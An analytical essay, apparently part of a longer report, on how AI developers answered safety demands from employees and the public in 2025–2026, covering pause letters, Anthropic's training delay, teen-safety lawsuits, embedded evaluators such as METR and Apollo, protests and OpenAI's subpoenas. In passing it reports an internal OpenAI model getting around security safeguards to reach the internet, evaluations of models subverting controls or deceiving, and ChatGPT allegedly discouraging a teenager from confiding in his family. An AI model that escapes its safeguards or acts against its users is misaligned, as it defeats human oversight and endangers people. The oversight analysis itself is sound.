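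Former employees can speak more freely than they could two years ago. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Under OpenAI's exit terms in early 2024, a former employee could have lost vested equity for publishing such an article.

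### Which demands succeeded

| Demand | Who made it | Response | Did conduct change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for Superalignment | One team, in private | Dismissed, perhaps concealed | No |
| An end to OpenAI's exit terms | Current and former staff, in public | Complied | Yes |
| "Right to Warn" | 13 people, in public | Compromised | Partly |
| Limits on military uses | Nearly 1,000 people, in public | Google dismissed it; OpenAI compromised or dismissed it, depending on its contract | Not at Google |
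| Union recognition at DeepMind | Staff and two unions, in public | Rejected, then pacified or bargained | Not yet |
| Coxon's call for responsible conduct | One person, in public | Acquiesced in words | Somewhat, but the cause is unclear |

The number of signers does not predict success well. The thirteen people who signed "Right to Warn" got more of what they asked for than the thousand who opposed military uses. What a company would lose by agreeing explains the difference better. A company can publish a policy at little expense, and no powerful constituent wanted OpenAI to keep its exit agreements. But the Pentagon wanted Google's models, and refusing it means losing contracts and perhaps much more.

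Publicity seems to help even a single employee. Superalignment's leaders were among the most senior researchers at OpenAI and could not get chips by asking for them, while Coxon, who was 27, got public answers from two chief executives within days. But Superalignment's leaders wanted a scarce resource, whereas the executives could accept Coxon's criticism without giving anything up. Six cases are also too few to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of how much a company would have to give up.

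### Demands that leave no public trace

Outsiders mostly see the private demands that fail. Suppose staff at a developer make 100 safety requests in a year and managers grant 70. If three of the 30 refusals lead someone to resign in public or talk to a reporter, outsiders learn of three requests, all refused, and may conclude that the company never listens. OpenAI's safety staff, for example, may have successfully argued for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but if so, the public saw only a company applying its own standards.

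The public record probably overstates how often developers and their staff are in conflict, because people whose demands were refused have more reason to speak than people who got their way. Some conflicts still stay hidden. OpenAI's exit agreements kept former staff from describing demands the company had refused, and an employee who expects to be ignored may never ask. The internal channels that SB 53 requires could provide better evidence if developers published how many concerns staff raised through them and how many led to a change.

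## How AI developers responded to safety demands from the public

Members of the public control little that a developer needs. Signing an open letter withholds nothing from the company, and a customer who leaves takes away only one subscription. Oliver's dependence predictor therefore suggests that developers will resist most public demands unless a court, a regulator or many customers back them.

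Polls show fairly clearly that most Americans want AI developed cautiously. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute found that 64% of Americans opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or at all. The institute campaigns for this position, and respondents give up nothing by choosing caution in a survey, so the polls are better evidence of which way opinion leans than of how much people would give up for safety.

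### Calls to stop or slow down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every developer to pause for at least six months the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. More than 30,000 people signed it, and no developer paused. Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched xAI four months later. Most developers dismissed the demand, and Altman mildly challenged it.

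According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), Amodei explained in September 2026 that he had thought the 2023 letter premature because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone. He wrote that studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to a pause in 2023, but by his own account models have since become capable enough to study, and he still rejects a pause.

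In October 2025 the institute organized a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The signers ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. No leading developer stopped its work. Executives have been more willing to sign statements that require no action from them. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI.

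The same nonprofit led a much more hostile statement on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, while racing to achieve it first. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company." The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They also include Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who campaigns for faster AI development (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

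One accusation is that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges." "Quietly" is an unfair description of the largest change, since Anthropic publicly announced in February that it was dropping its commitment to pause. The accusation that it lobbied for self-serving rules has more support, because its draft bill was confidential until Politico published it.

The statement had more than 1,000 signers within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). It did not visibly deter investors, who bought more than $81 billion of shares in the largest public offering on record. The signers urged readers to reject Anthropic's attempt to gain power, but made no specific demand that the company could meet.

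### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large dataset. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. It needed the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was not good enough.

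Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called a six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, but only after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

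*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

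#### How much time the delay buys

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, projected that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thought its model slightly underestimated the effect.

The figure is so low because Anthropic delayed one training run, not its research. Its staff can still test ideas on smaller models and improve existing ones, so the run should benefit from what they learn before it starts in January. Critics who want more time for safety work can fairly say that the delay mostly changes the order in which Anthropic does its work.

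The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it. The AI Futures Project expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay can exceed 14 days because the company waits again after each new model, but it is still modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and neither waiting period would add nearly that much time.

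All these figures come from one forecasting model, and the AI Futures Project considers them very uncertain. They measure only lost time, so the delay could be worth more than two or three days if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal.

#### Compliance, pacifying or Anthropic's own judgment

Nobody had asked for a six-week delay, so it did not comply with any of the public statements. The 2025 signers wanted a ban on superintelligence, and the protesters outside Anthropic's office on the day of its market debut wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote in the same essay that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable."

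Pacifying is more plausible, since Anthropic rejected the main demand and offered something smaller, along with a long public essay. The delay also did Anthropic no obvious harm with investors. Its shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though rumors of a breakthrough in cryptography had been circulating all weekend and may have contributed to the rise. However, Anthropic also moved more than 100 people away from building models, which is a large commitment if it only wanted to placate the public.

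Dario Amodei's offer to slow down largely failed to calm the critics, if that was its aim. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he wrote that Amodei was now offering to slow to about 85 km/h when he needed to stop the car.

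The dates best fit the third explanation, that Anthropic acted on its own judgment. The training run was due to start in November, so the company may well have decided to postpone it before the statement appeared on the 18th. Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace since September, after more than a thousand employees of frontier developers had asked for the means to slow down, so staff are a more likely source of pressure than the public. He also gave a political reason, presenting Anthropic's steps as a demonstration of principles he wants Congress to write into law, so the announcement was partly an attempt at influence.

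On this evidence, the delay is best recorded as Anthropic's own decision, though pacifying may have been a motive for how the company presented it. A dated record of the decision would help to settle the matter. So would Anthropic's conduct in January, if the model falls short of the new standard when fewer people are paying attention and a competitor has just released something better. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suspected that Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on later stages of their training anyway. An outside evaluator with access to the company's computing records could check that.

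### Demands over harm to users

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide that April. They alleged that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Besides damages, they asked the court to order age verification, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about self-harm, and audits by an independent monitor.

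OpenAI acknowledged the same day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It announced parental controls a week later and launched them at the end of September. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off some features, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. The company also began developing a way to estimate users' ages.

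In its November court reply, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said that he had broken its terms of use and that the model had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. In terms of the typology, OpenAI challenged the legal claim and compromised on the changes the parents wanted, introducing parental controls but not accepting an independent monitor. The controls work only if a parent sets them up and the teenager agrees to link accounts, so they would be least useful for a teenager who is hiding something.

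OpenAI faced other pressure besides the lawsuit. The day before the Raines sued, 44 attorneys general had warned AI companies that they would answer for harm to children, and in September the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. Still, OpenAI promised the controls within days of the suit, after offering ChatGPT for years without them.

In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in a single day, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides and delusions. Character.AI, a smaller company whose chatbots play characters, had faced similar claims since 2024, when Megan Garcia sued it and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of her case. That autumn Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots, giving up part of its audience.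 In January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

Settling a lawsuit is hard to classify because it is a form of bargaining that can also buffer the company from inspection. The families get something, and the company avoids a trial that might make its internal documents public and a judgment that other families could cite. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors is better evidence of conformity, because anyone under 18 can check whether it works.

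### Demands for outside scrutiny

Developers publish long safety reports on their models, but they write the reports themselves. Amodei conceded the problem in September, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit," as Ball reports. Outside testers often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests this late could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, wanted evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It has an interest in this proposal because it hoped to be one of those evaluators, but the argument doesn't depend on who does the evaluating.

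Amodei and Altman had both promised such access in September. Their companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The companies' later actions were therefore a response to the government as well as to evaluators and the public.

#### What the evaluators may see and publish

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the terms of access for six METR staff members. Anthropic gave them company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access.

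OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out an arrangement in November that gives each of four organizations a defined task. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

| Evaluator | Company | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access, who publish their own risk assessments |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, who study whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls |
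| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation |
| METR and Goodfire | OpenAI | Separate assessments, each within an agreed scope |

If the demand was for OpenAI to keep Altman's promise of "employee level" access, its response was a compromise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but thought OpenAI was retreating from the promise because it cited only the White House accord. OpenAI may have complied in full with the accord, which calls for less.

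#### Compliance or co-optation

Giving critics access can be seen as co-optation, because the company gains a reputation for openness from people who depend on it for that access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few people and is too close to Anthropic's staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those people. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties would usually have to withdraw from an audit.

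METR's first report from inside Anthropic is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free in the analysis.

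METR also corrected Anthropic in public, which a co-opted evaluator would have had every reason to avoid. In an August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR used figures from the private version of the report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

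Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. This may be true, and publishing methods for speeding up AI research probably wouldn't make AI safer. But the removal means that readers have to trust METR's conclusion, and that Anthropic decides what they can check. In Oliver's terms, Anthropic buffered part of its work from the public, although it let METR inspect it.

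Anthropic's arrangement so far looks more like compliance than co-optation, and OpenAI's is too new to judge. The test will be how a company responds when an evaluator raises an objection that would be expensive to act on. If METR advised against training a model and Anthropic went ahead without explanation, or if Anthropic ended METR's access after a damaging report, the critics would have been right to call the arrangement co-optation. If a company delayed a release because of what an evaluator found, that would be strong evidence of compliance.

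Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions it worked under. Without such permission, an evaluator that saw very little could unintentionally make a company look well inspected.

### Protests, boycotts and critical nonprofits

Protests against AI developers have mostly been small. In June 2025, several dozen people protested outside Google DeepMind's London office over the late safety documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, and others did the same at Google DeepMind in London, asking the companies to stop racing toward more powerful AI. Both companies carried on. On November 19, 2026, more than 100 people protested at Anthropic, including former employee Jacob Coxon. Anthropic has not accepted the ban they called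 for, and its 14-day wait is at most a very small step toward it.

A boycott had a more visible effect. When OpenAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026, the QuitGPT campaign urged people to cancel their subscriptions. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that American users removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on February 28 as on the day before, while Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart. Within days, Altman said OpenAI had rushed the deal, and the company added language against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

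This was a compromise, since OpenAI kept the contract. It is uncertain how much the boycott contributed, because staff at OpenAI and Google had been demanding the same limit. Removals can also quadruple for a day and still involve a small fraction of users. But customers had an easy alternative that week, and Oliver would expect them to have power when they do.

#### OpenAI's subpoenas

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized the company, including Encode, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. Nathan Calvin of Encode said in October that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home while he was having dinner with his wife. He said OpenAI was seeking his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was supporting SB 53 at the time, and Calvin accused OpenAI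 of using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the subpoenas were an ordinary part of Musk's lawsuit to stop OpenAI's restructuring. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding groups that had joined the dispute. Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk funded them. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said he would gladly have told OpenAI so if it had asked. He objected that OpenAI's lawyers wanted far more, including the group's communications with journalists and congressional offices about the restructuring.

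If Kwon's explanation is complete, the subpoenas were a step in a lawsuit, not a response to a safety demand. If OpenAI meant to burden its critics, the subpoenas come closest to what Oliver called control, because small groups that must pay lawyers have less time and money for criticism. The breadth of the requests is the best evidence for the groups' account. Questions about Musk's money fit the lawsuit, but OpenAI also asked for messages about a state safety bill, which have little to do with it. Some people at OpenAI were uneasy too, including Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, who wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great."

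Intimidation would be a strange tactic against groups whose main asset is publicity, and it probably hurt OpenAI more than it helped. Calvin's account spread widely, and four months later the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53.

### What the response depends on

| Demand | What stood behind it | What meeting it would cost | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or pause AI development | Signatures and opinion polls | The company's main business | Dismissed or challenged |
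| Protect young users | Lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity | Some features, users and legal fees | Compromised on the product, challenged or settled in court |
| Admit outside evaluators | A White House accord, competitors and evaluators | Some secrecy and some embarrassment | Anthropic largely complied, OpenAI compromised |
| Drop or limit the Pentagon deal | Customers who could switch | A government contract, or some of its terms | OpenAI compromised on the terms |

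As with staff demands, the number of people behind a public demand explains little about the response. More than 30,000 people asked for a pause in 2023 and got nothing, whereas parental controls came a month after one family sued. The number of people seems to matter only when they can take something away from the developer, as ChatGPT's users could.

Courts make more difference, though not only by issuing orders. OpenAI promised parental controls before any judge had ruled on the Raines' claims. A lawsuit obliges a company to respond, may expose its documents, and makes it expensive to do nothing. It also keeps the story in the news, so the effect of a possible judgment is hard to separate from the effect of publicity. Evaluators gained access to Anthropic without a court's involvement, so legal force is not always necessary.

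The burden of complying again fits the cases best. Developers conceded most where they could meet a demand and continue to build more powerful models, and refused where they could not. However, the less burdensome demands were also more specific, and a company can more easily agree to parental controls than to a vague call for responsibility. The 2023 letter named a threshold and a length of time and still failed, which suggests that burden matters more than clarity, though it is a single case.

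Lawsuits have so far helped people who could show an injury, but a demand to slow down has no injured plaintiff. That may be changing, as Hiscott and Hendrycks report that AI companies now face lawsuits over loss of control of their systems. Amodei wrote in November that obeying AI legislation should not shield developers from liability for harm, a position Mowshowitz supports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). If courts accept such claims, developers could face a direct cost for moving too fast, which no open letter has yet imposed.
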